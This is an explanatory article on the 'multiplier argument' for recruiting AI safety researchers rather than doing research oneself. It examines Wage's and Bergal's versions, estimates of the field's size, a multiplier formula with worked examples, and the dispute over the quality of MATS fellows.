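# The multiplier argument for recruiting AI safety researchers instead of doing the research oneself

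## The choice between doing AI safety research and bringing in others to do it

According to the multiplier argument, a person who worries about the dangers of artificial intelligence does more good by bringing one or more able people into AI safety than by spending the same working time on research. The argument is relevant to the careers of a few thousand people and to how the foundations that pay them divide their grants.

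AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, sorts the work into four areas. In risk assessment, researchers measure what a system can do, such as how much it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Others try to build trustworthy systems, for instance by filtering weapons-related material out of the training text. Control means monitoring a system once it is running and being able to intervene. Societal resilience means preparing for the failures and misuse that get past every other defence, for example by screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA.

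People who make the multiplier argument usually have the most extreme harms from AI in mind. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work, lists among these harms the loss of human control to highly intelligent AI systems and the use of AI by a dangerous group to seize and keep power (*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 2026). Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) uses "AI safety" to mean any work that reduces catastrophic risk from AI, whether technical research or policy. The term has to be this broad for the multiplier argument, because many recruits don't do technical research.

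### Direct work and field-building

Direct work is research or policy work on AI safety itself, such as testing whether a model hides dangerous abilities or drafting a bill on AI. Field-building is recruiting, training and supporting the people who do direct work. Some funders call it capacity-building, the largest being Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Bergal wrote *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) as a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave away over $150 million in 2025.

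Much of that money goes to fellowships, where newcomers work under an experienced supervisor for some months. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, ran one in Washington from June to August 2026. Each fellow carried out a research project with expert guidance and got to know people already in the field, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). The best-known technical programme is MATS, which a few Stanford students started as a part-time project. Fellowships also steer their fellows towards particular problems. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg treats each project offered by MATS and three similar programmes as a bet by senior people on what the next researchers should learn.

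University groups reach people earlier. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety students and made most of his close friends there. At one of the group's retreats he met the head of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control AI systems. Kaufman then did a MATS fellowship at Redwood and joined its staff, according to an account Bergal collected. BlueDot Impact, with a staff of seven, runs courses on AI safety and helps its students find jobs. Career advice can be as brief as a single call. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, was expecting to go into finance when he spoke to 80,000 Hours as an undergraduate. Nanda says the call showed him that he was being too perfectionist about the decision and put him in touch with people working on AI safety.

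The two kinds of work overlap. A professor may publish research while training dozens of students. The Center for AI Safety has its own research programme, and its *Field Building Projects* lists workshops, competitions and fellowships to support other people's research. 80,000 Hours also counts grantmakers, podcasters and managers of research teams as field-builders. The multiplier argument applies most clearly to those who recruit and train, because one can at least count the people they bring in.

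### Marginal value and counterfactual value

Suppose Ruth, a competent researcher with several years' experience, has funding for the next two years and can use it in one of two ways. She can continue her research on tests that detect when a model is hiding what it can do. Or she can spend the two years at a large university, teaching a course on AI safety, running reading groups, and talking one to one with students and young engineers who might move into the field. Her salary and hours are the same either way, and she goes back to research afterwards.

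Ruth needs two ideas to compare these options. The first is marginal value, which is what one more unit of something adds, given what is already there. It can differ greatly from the average value. Suppose ten researchers at an institute produce twenty useful results a year, or two each. If an eleventh joins and the total rises to twenty-one, the marginal value of the eleventh is one result, half the average, perhaps because the institute was already short of something other than researchers.

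AI safety organisations report a shortage of this kind. MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that senior people who can supervise others are scarce, and that each can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers. An organisation in this position may gain much more from another supervisor than from another junior. Ruth's question is therefore about what the next researcher or the next recruiter would add, and the past achievements of AI safety research or field-building do not settle it.

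Counterfactual value is the difference between the world in which someone acts and the world in which they do not. If Ruth gives up her research post, someone else may fill it. If she would produce ten useful results in the post and the runner-up would produce eight, then by staying she adds two results to what the post yields, plus whatever the runner-up does elsewhere. Crediting her with all ten overstates her contribution. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, that only a small fraction of them have what the employer wants, and that the gap between the best candidate and the next is therefore often significant. Where that is true, a strong researcher's counterfactual value is closer to their total output.

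The same test applies to recruiting. A student who takes Ruth's course and later becomes a researcher might have become one anyway. Julian Hazell, who worked on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that a career grant and a GovAI fellowship made him useful much sooner. In a case like his, the counterfactual value of the help is the time it saved, which is worth something but far less than a whole career.

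Ruth has to judge her course and her research by the same standard. If she discounts students who would have entered the field anyway, she also has to discount research that a runner-up would have done in her place. Discounting only one option biases the comparison towards the other.

### The size of the field

How much one more person adds to the field depends partly on how many people already work in it. 80,000 Hours estimates that the field had a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. The 2025 figure comes from McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists the known organisations and estimates the number of staff at each from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The estimates are in full-time equivalents, so two half-time people count as one.

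| Full-time equivalents | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical (policy, governance, advocacy) | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

Taken at face value, the totals imply growth of about 40% a year. Some of that apparent growth comes from better counting, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list left out. McAleese fitted curves to the 2025 list alone and got lower rates of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. But McAleese assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers of 2025 also appear in the data for 2010. As a commenter pointed out, the revised figures put more than a hundred technical researchers in the field in 2016, which is hard to reconcile with a few dozen people in all a year later. If the early years are too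 high, the fitted growth rates are probably too low.

The total for 2025 may also be too low. One reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and McAleese conceded that the method misses staff who work on safety only some of the time. Another reader noticed that revisions had consistently raised the figures for past years and suggested that the true number might exceed the count by 50 to 100%. McAleese attributed part of these increases to the changed assumption about staffing. The count also mixes the two kinds of work, because it includes the staff of MATS and of Constellation, a research centre and shared workspace in Berkeley that also runs fellowships. It is safe to say that the 2025 total was over a thousand, but any more exact figure is a guess.

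The only figure for 2026 is a rough estimate from 80,000 Hours, which said in February that "only a few thousand people" were focused on the most important challenges from AI. It did not link that estimate to McAleese's list of organisations, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't show that the field doubled or tripled within months.

Narrower definitions give much smaller numbers. Alignment, as most researchers use the term, means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* (2026), a short post, covers only the alignment of systems that far outstrip human ability. Its two authors, who do not work on alignment themselves, could name only a handful of groups working on this, and wrote that most of the AI safety community does less direct work such as capability evaluations, control and policy. A commenter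 objected that lessons from aligning present-day models are likely to carry over, and put the number of people on "direct alignment work" at a few hundred. This dispute over definitions matters to a recruiter because ten new people would enlarge a field of 1,100 by a little under 1%, but a specialty of 300 by more than 3%.

### The call for more field-builders

In its 2026 review of field-building as a career, 80,000 Hours calls the work "badly neglected" and ranks it among the most important paths for reducing catastrophic risk from AI. It also recommends field-building to people who would do well in research or policy. It argues that someone who fits many different roles may be an excellent fit for this one, and reports seeing many people leave promising research or policy careers and do more good as field-builders. Bergal similarly argues that many of the marginal hires at the larger safety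 organisations would have more impact if they switched to field-building.

80,000 Hours bases its claim that field-building is neglected partly on conversations with leaders of organisations across the field. They broadly agreed that many people in direct roles should be doing field-building instead, and that good field-builders are very hard to hire. This is the weakest part of its case, because 80,000 Hours does not say how many leaders it spoke to or how it chose them, and is itself a field-building organisation.

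Constellation and Kairos, an organisation that supports university groups, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 fellows of other kinds. Even a balanced field would train far more researchers than organisers, because one organiser can support many researchers, so the ratio alone is weak evidence of a shortage of organisers. Hiring gives stronger evidence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of a three-month policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job it advertised at the same time helping to run the fellowship. Organisers also tend to leave for research. Most participants so far in Kairos's fellowship for people who build university AI safety groups have gone on to research roles.

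Research organisations are also short of experienced researchers. The managers MATS Research interviewed do not have time to train juniors, so they look for people who can set their own agenda and contribute immediately. The interviews also suggested growing demand for people who manage and support the research of others. Ruth has several years of research experience and some talent for teaching, so she could expect offers for both kinds of role.

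## The multiplier argument, premise by premise

An early version of the multiplier argument, which does not mention AI, appears in *The haste consideration* (Wage, 2012), a post on the 80,000 Hours blog. It was written for effective altruists, meaning people who devote a large part of their lives to doing as much good as possible. The post mainly argues that resources for improving the world are worth far more if they arrive sooner. The case for recruiting is a step towards that conclusion, but it can be considered on its own, and it is easy to check because so much of it is true by definition.

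### Two worlds

Wage compares two ways in which the rest of your life could go. As a list of premises, the comparison runs like this:

1. In world 1, you do nothing altruistic for two years and then do as much good as you can for the rest of your life. Call the total G.
2. In world 2, you spend the same two years trying to bring people in, and you convince one person.
3. That person would otherwise have done nothing altruistic.
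4. That person is at least as effective as you are at improving the world, and therefore does at least G.
5. After the two years, you do nothing altruistic yourself.

Therefore world 2 is at least as good as world 1.

Under premise 3, everything the recruit does counts as a gain from your two years. Under premise 4, that gain is at least G, which is all the good in world 1. The conclusion follows by stipulation, as Wage says, so no evidence can refute it. Evidence can only show that the premises seldom hold, for instance because hardly anyone can find such a person within two years. Wage guessed, without data, that most people could do it in less time if they were strategic.

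Many people object that world 1 might still be better, because after the two idle years you might convince ten people who are each at least as good as you, and ten recruits are surely worth more than one. The objection fails because the ten recruits count toward G, the good you do in world 1. Under premise 4, the recruit in world 2 does at least G, however large G is. If you would have brought in ten people, the recruit also brings in ten, or does something else at least as valuable.

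The objection does show how demanding premise 4 is. Someone who matches you as a researcher but is unpersuasive is not "at least as effective" as you if you would have persuaded ten others. The recruit has to match your whole remaining contribution, including everything the people you brought in would have gone on to do. So the better you are at recruiting, the harder it is to find a recruit who satisfies the premise.

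Neither world is a realistic plan, because Ruth would not sit idle for two years or retire after recruiting. Suppose she recruits one person who satisfies the premises and then returns to research. Ruth contributes G and her recruit contributes at least G. If she had stayed in research throughout, the total would have been G plus two years of research. She is therefore choosing between adding at least G, the value of the rest of her career, and adding two years of research.

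This last step assumes that Ruth's work and her recruit's work add up, without either making the other less valuable. The comparison of the two worlds did not need this assumption, because only one person was doing good in each. The work would not add up fully if Ruth and her recruit competed for the same post or the same few promising projects. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) makes a similar point about whole movements in a foreword from 2017. Larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, and extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns, so doubling a movement's size might make it much less than twice as valuable. The loss is probably small for a single recruit in a field of a thousand or more, but it matters more when thousands of people take the same advice.

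Wage's second lesson, which gave the post its title, is that if you spend the next two years on something at least as good as recruiting, they will plausibly be more valuable than the rest of your life. Starting a career with years of study and no altruistic work therefore has a major drawback. This lesson depends heavily on recruits going on to recruit others. If your recruit only did research for a fixed number of years, you could recruit a similar person ten years later and gain about as much, unless the problem was urgent. An early recruit is worth more mainly because that person has more time to bring in others. Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, and Carey, in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, replied that movements eventually stop growing, which makes an early start less valuable than it seems.

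### The version for AI safety

Asya Bergal restated the multiplier argument for AI safety in March 2026, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. You can spend a little time either on direct work or on getting an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of their life. Recruiting the friend is most likely better, because it almost doubles your lifetime impact. Bergal calls this the "naive case" and does not treat it as a proof.

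An older version of the argument, in 80,000 Hours' *Building effective altruism*, is about money. One person pledges to give 10% of their income to effective charities. Another makes the same pledge and persuades a friend to make it too, and probably does about twice as much good. The doubling is easy to accept because talking to a friend does not reduce anyone's donations. Ruth, however, loses an hour of research for every hour she teaches, so her gain from recruiting has to make up for the lost research. The same profile has a better comparison for her, because it includes the cost of recruiting. By 2014, members of Giving What We Can, the organisation that collects these pledges, had given more than $6 to effective charities for every $1 it had spent on building its membership.

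Bergal's friend is "equally talented", while Wage's recruit is "at least as effective". By effectiveness, Wage means what a person ends up achieving, and a talented friend can still choose a useless project or leave after three years. Wage's conclusion follows with certainty because the premises already include success. Bergal's premises are much easier to satisfy, but they make the conclusion only likely.

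According to Bergal, the argument depends on two premises, one about how good your own direct work would have been and the other about how feasible it is to convince people of similar talent. Most of the post is about the second. Bergal considers whether careers depend too much on chance for anyone to steer them, and responds with surveys and personal accounts from people now in the field, many of whom credit a particular group or programme. If these accounts are right, deliberate efforts do change careers. The accounts are weaker evidence that a given recruiter can find someone equally talented, because the people in them met many recruiters of differing ability.

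Bergal says much less about the value of the direct work given up. Bergal admits to having no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work and offers intuitions instead, but also mentions that direct work can attract people to the field by creating evidence that there is important work to do.

The argument can fail even if both premises are true. In Bergal's example, the friend works in the field "for the rest of their life" and does work that you think is important. A recruiter can be right about a friend's talent and persuade them to join, but still be wrong about how long they will stay or what they will work on.

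### Three conclusions

People often treat three different conclusions of the multiplier argument as one. The most modest is that recruiting one equal, who would otherwise have contributed nothing, is worth a career. Wage's argument establishes this, provided that "a career" means the years the recruiter has left and "equal" covers everything the recruiter would have achieved in them. This conditional claim gives Ruth a good reason to take recruiting seriously, but she cannot tell from it whether she will find such a person.

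A bolder conclusion is that recruiting beats research for most people now. The argument alone cannot support this, because whether it holds for most people now is a question of fact. Wage's guess about what most people could do in two years would support it, if true. Bergal's claim is narrower. It covers marginal hires at the larger safety organisations, and assumes that many of these hires could found a field-building organisation or be among its first employees. When Bergal put this to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, Shlegeris did not know how many could do this, but thought that those who could should strongly consider it. Shlegeris also compared Redwood with MATS as ways to get more technical safety research done, and found it very unclear which was better, though MATS looked at least competitive. This is a concession to field-building from someone who runs a research organisation,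 but it falls well short of saying that most researchers should switch.

*AI safety undervalues founders*, by one of the leaders of MATS, supports the bolder conclusion with growth rates. Applications to MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year from mentors and 1.8-fold from fellows, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. At that rate the field would grow about sixfold in eight years, and the post discusses growth of ten to a hundredfold. It concludes that training programmes and founders are the main constraint. These figures support founding organisations more than they support persuading students. If applicants are already multiplying faster than the field can take them in, another applicant adds little, so creating places for applicants may be much more useful.

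A critic in the comments disputed even the case for founders. Large existing organisations can absorb plenty of talent, the critic wrote, so anyone who only wants the field to grow could join one. The critic also thought that the founders of the best organisations wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problems while running them. The author replied that founders should work out their ideas thoroughly but need not publish original research to do so. If the critic is right, some people have to do research before they can recruit or lead well, and comparing two years of research with two years of recruiting leaves out part of the value of research.

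The word "now" also matters. Cotton-Barratt argues that effects on growth are a key consideration when a movement is young, and that direct work is usually better once the movement is relatively mature. A claim about what most people should do can therefore become false as the movement matures. It can also become false because people act on it, since each researcher who switches to recruiting leaves fewer people doing research.

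All the value of recruiting comes from direct work that somebody eventually does, so the boldest conclusion, that everyone should recruit, cannot be right. If every recruit only recruits, and their recruits do the same, nobody ever does any direct work and G is zero. Wage's premises still hold in this case, because the recruit in world 2 does at least zero, and world 2 is still at least as good as world 1, although neither has any value.

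Critics sometimes compare the argument to a pyramid scheme for this reason. The philosopher Toby Ord answered the comparison in a comment on Wage's post, which Tomasik reproduces. In a pyramid scheme, people at each level profit from those below them, and most participants lose because the population is finite. But recruiters for a cause take no private benefit from their recruits. Ord compared them to Google's founders, who had good reason to spend some time hiring programmers, and then hiring people to do the hiring. He thought, however, that an organisation would be much more convincing to newcomers if it spent a large part of its time on its own work, and tentatively suggested about half.

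If Ord is right, a field needs direct work even for the sake of its own growth. Cotton-Barratt's reasons are that direct work demonstrates commitment and makes an area more credible by showing that there is something productive to do there. People can also combine direct work with field-building. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, told Bergal that researchers should spend a larger fraction of their time on field-building, and that the two kinds of work complement each other. On that view, Ruth might do best to stay in research and teach one evening a week.

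### The multiplier as a formula

To find out whether the bolder conclusion holds for a particular person, one can write the multiplier as a product of factors and estimate them one at a time:

M = (n × c × q × u × k × W) / D

M is the value produced by time spent recruiting, divided by the value of the direct work given up. Recruiting produces more value when M is above 1. The table defines each factor and gives its value in Wage's case, for someone with a 40-year career.

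| Factor | Definition | Wage's case |
|---|---|---|
| People reached (n) | The number of people the recruiter seriously tries to bring in | 1 |
| Counterfactual share (c) | How much the recruiter raises the chance that a given person enters the field | 1 |
| Relative quality (q) | A recruit's output per year, as a fraction of what the recruiter would have produced on the same problem | 1 |
| Usefulness of direction (u) | The value of what the recruit works on, relative to what the recruiter would have worked on; it can be zero or negative | 1 |
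| Compounding factor (k) | The amount by which a recruit's own recruits raise the total; 1 if there are none | 1 |
| Recruit's working time (W) | The years a recruit works in the field, discounted for delay and for the chance of leaving | 38 |
| Direct work forgone (D) | The discounted value of the work the recruiter would otherwise have done, in years of that work | 2 |

Multiplying n by c gives the expected number of extra people in the field. If Ruth tries to bring in 20 students and raises each one's chance of joining by five percentage points, the product is 1, the same as for Wage's single certain recruit. 80,000 Hours uses this calculation to credit BlueDot Impact with nearly 100 careers, assuming its courses made each of nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join.

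The formula separates q from u because able researchers don't always choose useful problems. A recruit as able as Ruth who works on something useless has a q of 1 and a u of 0, and adds nothing. If the work does harm, u is negative and so is M.

Multiplying averages can overstate a recruiter's impact. Suppose Ruth teaches two students. One is as productive as she is and would have joined anyway, so c is 0 and q is 1. The other joins only because of her and is a fifth as productive, so c is 1 and q is 0.2. The average c is 0.5 and the average q is 0.6, so two people at those averages would add the equivalent of 0.6 of a researcher as productive as Ruth. The true figure is 0.2, because she changed only the weaker student's career. To avoid this error, q has to describe only the people whose careers the recruiter changed, who may not include the strongest people on a course. The same applies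 to u and W.

### Wage's case in numbers

The 40-year career in the table is a conventional figure. 80,000 Hours takes its name from it: 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years, as Benjamin Todd explained in an interview with the Hoover Institution. Two of the 40 years go on recruiting. The recruit then matches the 38 that remain, so W is 38. The recruiter gives up two years of direct work, so D is 2:

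M = (1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 38) / 2 = 19

On these assumptions, two years of recruiting are worth 19 times as much as two years of research. The 2 in the denominator represents the two years of research that a working researcher would give up to recruit. Wage's own comparison doesn't include this loss, since you do nothing useful in the first two years of world 1.

All five factors with the value 1 are assumptions. Premise 2 is that you convince one person, which sets n to 1 and rules out failure. Premise 3 is that this person would otherwise have done nothing, which sets c to 1 when combined with certain success. Premise 4 covers q, u and k together, because someone "at least as effective" as you over a lifetime can be much less able or work on a much worse problem only if they make up for it elsewhere. The figure for W is an assumption too. It requires the recruit to start on the day your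 two years end and stay as long as you would have, and a year of work in 2060 to be worth as much as a year of work today.

Premise 4 already includes the recruit's own recruiting, so anyone who accepts it and then multiplies by a compounding factor, k, of 2 because the recruit will bring in others counts the same people twice. In the example, k is 1 because neither the recruiter nor the recruit brings in anyone during the 38 years. If the recruiter would have brought people in during that time, G would be worth more than 38 years of research, the recruit would have to match the larger total, and M would be higher than 19.

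A multiplier of 19 and Bergal's "almost a factor of 2" describe the same gain. Someone who never recruits contributes 40 years of work. If they spend two years recruiting one person, the two contribute 38 years each, or 76 in total, which is 1.9 times as much. Bergal's figure compares that total with a whole career, while M is the recruit's 38 years divided by the two years given up. If recruiting the same person took only two months, M would rise to about 239, but lifetime impact would still not quite double. A very high multiplier may therefore apply only to a small amount of time. To keep getting that multiplier, the recruiter needs more people who are just as good and just as easy to persuade.

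With W at 38 and D at 2, recruiting does more good than research as long as the other five factors multiply to more than 2/38, or about 5%. One factor can therefore be quite low without changing the conclusion. A recruit a tenth as productive as the recruiter, for example, would still give an M of 1.9. But several low factors together can bring M below 1. If the recruiter reaches one person, raises that person's chance of joining by ten percentage points, and the person is half as productive, M is 0.95, and the recruiter would have done slightly more good by staying in research.

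## Whether recruits are as good as the recruiter

Wage and Bergal both assume that the recruit is as good as the recruiter (a relative quality, q, of 1). This would be nearly true of almost any recruit if all researchers produced about the same amount. But if a few people produce much of the value, a researcher far above average will rarely meet an equal, let alone recruit one within two years.

### How unequal research output is

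Output is heavy-tailed when a few extreme cases account for a large share of the total. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd reviewed evidence on the share that comes from the top 1% in a range of occupations. Among scientists with long careers, the most cited 1% receive about 7% of all citations, and the most prolific 1% write 4% of all papers. That share of papers is only slightly more than the 3.7% of output that the top 1% produce in jobs such as cooking. Start-ups are far more unequal. Among companies funded by Y Combinator, an investor in young firms, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the market value.

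Citations probably exaggerate differences in ability, because researchers tend to cite papers that others already cite. One commenter on Daniel and Todd's forum post argued that funding someone slightly below the best will probably produce work that is not much worse, even if the best person collects a thousand more citations. Paper counts understate differences in ability, because a trivial paper counts as much as an important one.

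Both figures come from a model of scientists in general, and output may be more unequal among AI safety researchers. The model leaves out people who write a paper or two and then quit research, as some recruits will. Daniel and Todd also found that output tends to be more unequal in groups that have already passed a demanding selection process, though they did not know how generally this holds.

### How many recruits it takes to break even

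Suppose the value of research is as unequal as citations are. In a field of 100 people whose average output is one unit a year, the best researcher would then produce 7 units a year. Ruth is an average researcher, her colleague Leon is the best one, and each is considering giving up two years of research to recruit. Ruth would lose 2 units and Leon 14. If their recruits are average, q is 1 for Ruth and about 0.14 for Leon.

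The table gives the number of recruits each of them needs to break even, assuming that the recruits work on equally useful problems and recruit nobody themselves. It counts only people who would not otherwise have joined.

| Years each recruit works in the field (W) | Recruits Ruth needs | Recruits Leon needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

Leon always needs seven times as many recruits as Ruth. In Wage's case, the recruit stays for 38 years, so Leon needs only about a 40% chance of bringing in one person. If each recruit gives the field just two useful years, Leon needs seven recruits. Unequal output therefore makes the multiplier argument much weaker for the best researchers, but does not refute it. Leon could improve the odds by attracting better people, since a well-known researcher hears from more strong students and may teach them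 more. But to get the same multiplier as Ruth, Leon would need recruits seven times as good as hers, or seven times as many.

A researcher in the middle of the field can more easily find recruits who match them on average than it may seem, because a few very productive people pull the field's average above what a typical researcher produces. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) suggests that a log-normal curve usually fits productivity data better than the more extreme power law. If output follows that curve and the top 1% produce 7% of it, the middle-ranked researcher produces only about 70% of the average. For that researcher, people drawn at random from the field would have an average q of about 1.4, although half of them would be weaker than the researcher. But new recruits are not a random sample of the field, because established researchers have already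 got through several rounds of hiring and many recruits never will.

### The dispute over MATS fellows

Much of the evidence about the quality of recruits comes from the MATS fellowship, and people who know it well disagree about what it shows. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, dismissed the worry that fast growth would dilute the field, arguing that training programmes and funders can keep their standards high and that total impact would probably rise even if the average researcher got weaker. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in November 2025 that filtering people out has a downside, because those who miss out on resources they think they deserve may push to lower the field's standards, which makes good candidates harder to recognise. If Habryka is right, a weak recruit can add little and also reduce the value of other people's work.

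Kidd answered that MATS had raised its bar with every cohort for four years and had felt little pressure from rejected applicants. Habryka was astonished, and thought it obvious that the median fellow had got worse over the last few cohorts. By the end of the programme, Habryka wrote, half the fellows "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk" (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). Kidd called this incorrect, noting that the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of applicants who completed every stage). Kidd added that measures of technical ability had risen consistently, including mentors' ratings and scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test.

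Kidd and Habryka were judging fellows by different standards. Kidd mainly judged their ability to carry out research, especially experiments on machine learning systems, and was glad that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy. Habryka puts little value on extra machine learning skill and wants people who understand the danger and care about it. Both could be right, because fellows may now be better engineers but have a weaker grasp of why the work matters. Habryka suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors wanted only technical skill, and Kidd largely agreed that mentors' priorities had shifted that way.

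The acceptance rate cannot settle the dispute, because it can fall without the fellows getting any better. Suppose 300 people apply to a programme, 100 of them are strong, and it accepts those 100. The next year a similar 300 apply, along with 1,700 weak candidates. If the programme again picks the 100 strong ones, its acceptance rate falls from 33% to 5%, but its fellows are as good as before. Applications to MATS did grow quickly, from 878 completed applications for its seventh cohort to 1,454 for its eighth. Habryka argued that the programme increasingly attracts people who want well-paid industry jobs and have an incentive to look good on its criteria. If so, one would expect the acceptance rate to fall. Kidd replied that the rate was part of the full picture and not meant as a rebuttal by itself.

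An alumnus who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts partly supported each side. Some fellows in the eighth seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned. The alumnus guessed that quality had fallen slightly. The fourth cohort had more people who were deeply impressive and more who were very incompetent. If the best few fellows account for much of a cohort's value, this difference in spread could matter more than any change in the median.

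In May 2026 MATS (2026) completed 31 short analyses of how it selects fellows. One of them, *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, compares mentors' ratings for cohorts six to nine. The averages were 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10, with no steady rise or decline. Mentors score four qualities separately, including knowledge of AI safety, but MATS found that a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in scores. A mentor who admires a fellow's experiments tends to give high marks for everything, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether fellows understand the risk.

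The coding test results give Habryka some support. In cohorts seven to nine, applicants with higher CodeSignal scores were more likely to get in, but MATS found that their mentors did not rate them higher overall. Mentors gave them somewhat lower marks for "mission alignment", roughly commitment to the programme's purpose, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Selecting for coding skill may have brought in less committed people, but these correlations could also appear if coding skill and commitment were unrelated among applicants as a whole. If applicants can get in through either strong coding or strong commitment, the weaker coders among those admitted will tend to be the committed ones.

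MATS considers more than technical skill when selecting applicants. Its summer 2026 application asked them to rank the risks from AI and scored their answers against a reference ranking. MATS reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Agreeing with a reference ranking is an easier test than explaining why AI is dangerous, so these results don't answer Habryka's complaint.

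### What fellows went on to publish

Papers are a more concrete measure than ratings. The table combines each cohort's subgroups from the records MATS used in May 2026.

| Cohort | Fellows tracked | Share with at least one paper | Mean citations per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 65% | 44 |
| 6 | 75 | 76% | 35 |
| 7 | 73 | 77% | 16 |
| 8 | 96 | 59% | 7 |
| 9 | 87 | 14% | 2 |

The fall in the last two rows is weak evidence about quality, because the sixth cohort had about two years to publish and the ninth only about six months. Citations take even longer to build up. The rise between the fifth and seventh cohorts is more informative, since a larger share of the seventh had published despite having less time. This favours Kidd's view that fellows have become better at producing research, although publishing one paper is a low bar and the groups are small. None of these numbers measures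 q, because that would require comparing the fellows with the people who recruited or taught them, at the same career stage and on similar problems.

### Finding one exceptional person

Heavy-tailed output can also favour recruiting. 80,000 Hours argues that because top performers are much more productive than their peers, the field gains disproportionately from recruiting them. If Ruth recruits someone as productive as Leon, that person will produce more in six years than she would in a forty-year career.

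If Ruth's recruits were a random draw from the field, about one in a hundred would be as good as Leon, and with 20 recruits she would have an 18% chance of finding at least one. The break-even table already accounts for that chance, because its average of one unit a year per recruit includes the rare recruit who produces seven. Adding a bonus for exceptional recruits would count them twice. They strengthen the case for recruiting only if the recruiter can find them more often than a random draw would produce them.

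MATS may have managed this. It reports that 10% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. One alumnus, Marius Hobbhahn, says Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Founding an organisation can create work for many other people, though it does not prove that the founder is exceptional. A lone recruiter like Ruth should expect a lower rate, because she has neither MATS's mentors nor its choice of applicants.

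Whether a recruiter can beat chance depends on how well early signs predict later output. Success can be very unequal and still be unpredictable, as in a lottery. Success in science is somewhat predictable. 80,000 Hours reports that scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later publications, and that early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck.

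The evidence from AI safety is less encouraging. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites one senior researcher's assessment of how promising 60 junior researchers seemed at first and how they looked later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale (the standard deviation was 1.37). The two strongest performers were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Two people are a tiny sample, but in a heavy-tailed field they are the ones a recruiter would most want to find. LawrenceC, who collected these ratings, recalls in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* applying twice for OpenAI internships without getting an interview. LawrenceC later worked at Redwood Research.

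MATS also has trouble judging its applicants. In three cohorts, applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, and MATS concluded that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". These figures cover only admitted applicants, so applications may be better at separating strong from weak candidates across the whole pool. A formula based on applications was moderately good at predicting which fellows would publish. Given one fellow who had published and one who had not, it picked the published fellow about three times in four. However, MATS tested the formula on the same fellows it had used to build it, which inflates its measured accuracy. MATS also found that reviewers' scores for the research plans fellows wrote during the programme had almost no relation to whether the fellows later published.

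Recruiters benefit from predicting performance even moderately well. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) says that even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with job performance. Suppose a recruiter's measure has a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of output, and output is as unequal as in Ruth and Leon's field. The top 5% of applicants on that measure would be about 2.2 times as productive as the average applicant. With perfect prediction, the figure would be 4.3. A selective recruiter who is an average researcher can therefore hope for a q well above 1, if enough people apply and the average applicant is not much weaker than the average researcher.

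But an olympiad medal or a strong first paper is just as visible to universities, AI companies and other safety programmes. The people Ruth can most easily identify as exceptional may be the most likely to enter the field without her.

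## Whether recruits would have entered the field anyway

Suppose someone is choosing between direct work and a job at 80,000 Hours, where they expect to lead two other people into direct work. Two people will probably do more than one, so the 80,000 Hours job looks better if neither recruit would have entered the field without help. In the multiplier formula, c, the counterfactual share, accounts for the possibility that they would have.

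Under Wage's demanding conditions, a recruit counts in full only if they would have contributed nothing without the recruiter and now contribute at least as much as the recruiter would have by doing the research. Anyone who could expect two such recruits should probably go into recruiting. But most people who end up in a valuable role had some chance of hearing about it anyway, and some chance of finding a different valuable role. How much to discount a recruit for this depends on how well the job market matches people to work. If it matches them well, an able and interested student will enter the field even without the recruiter, who affects only how they get there.

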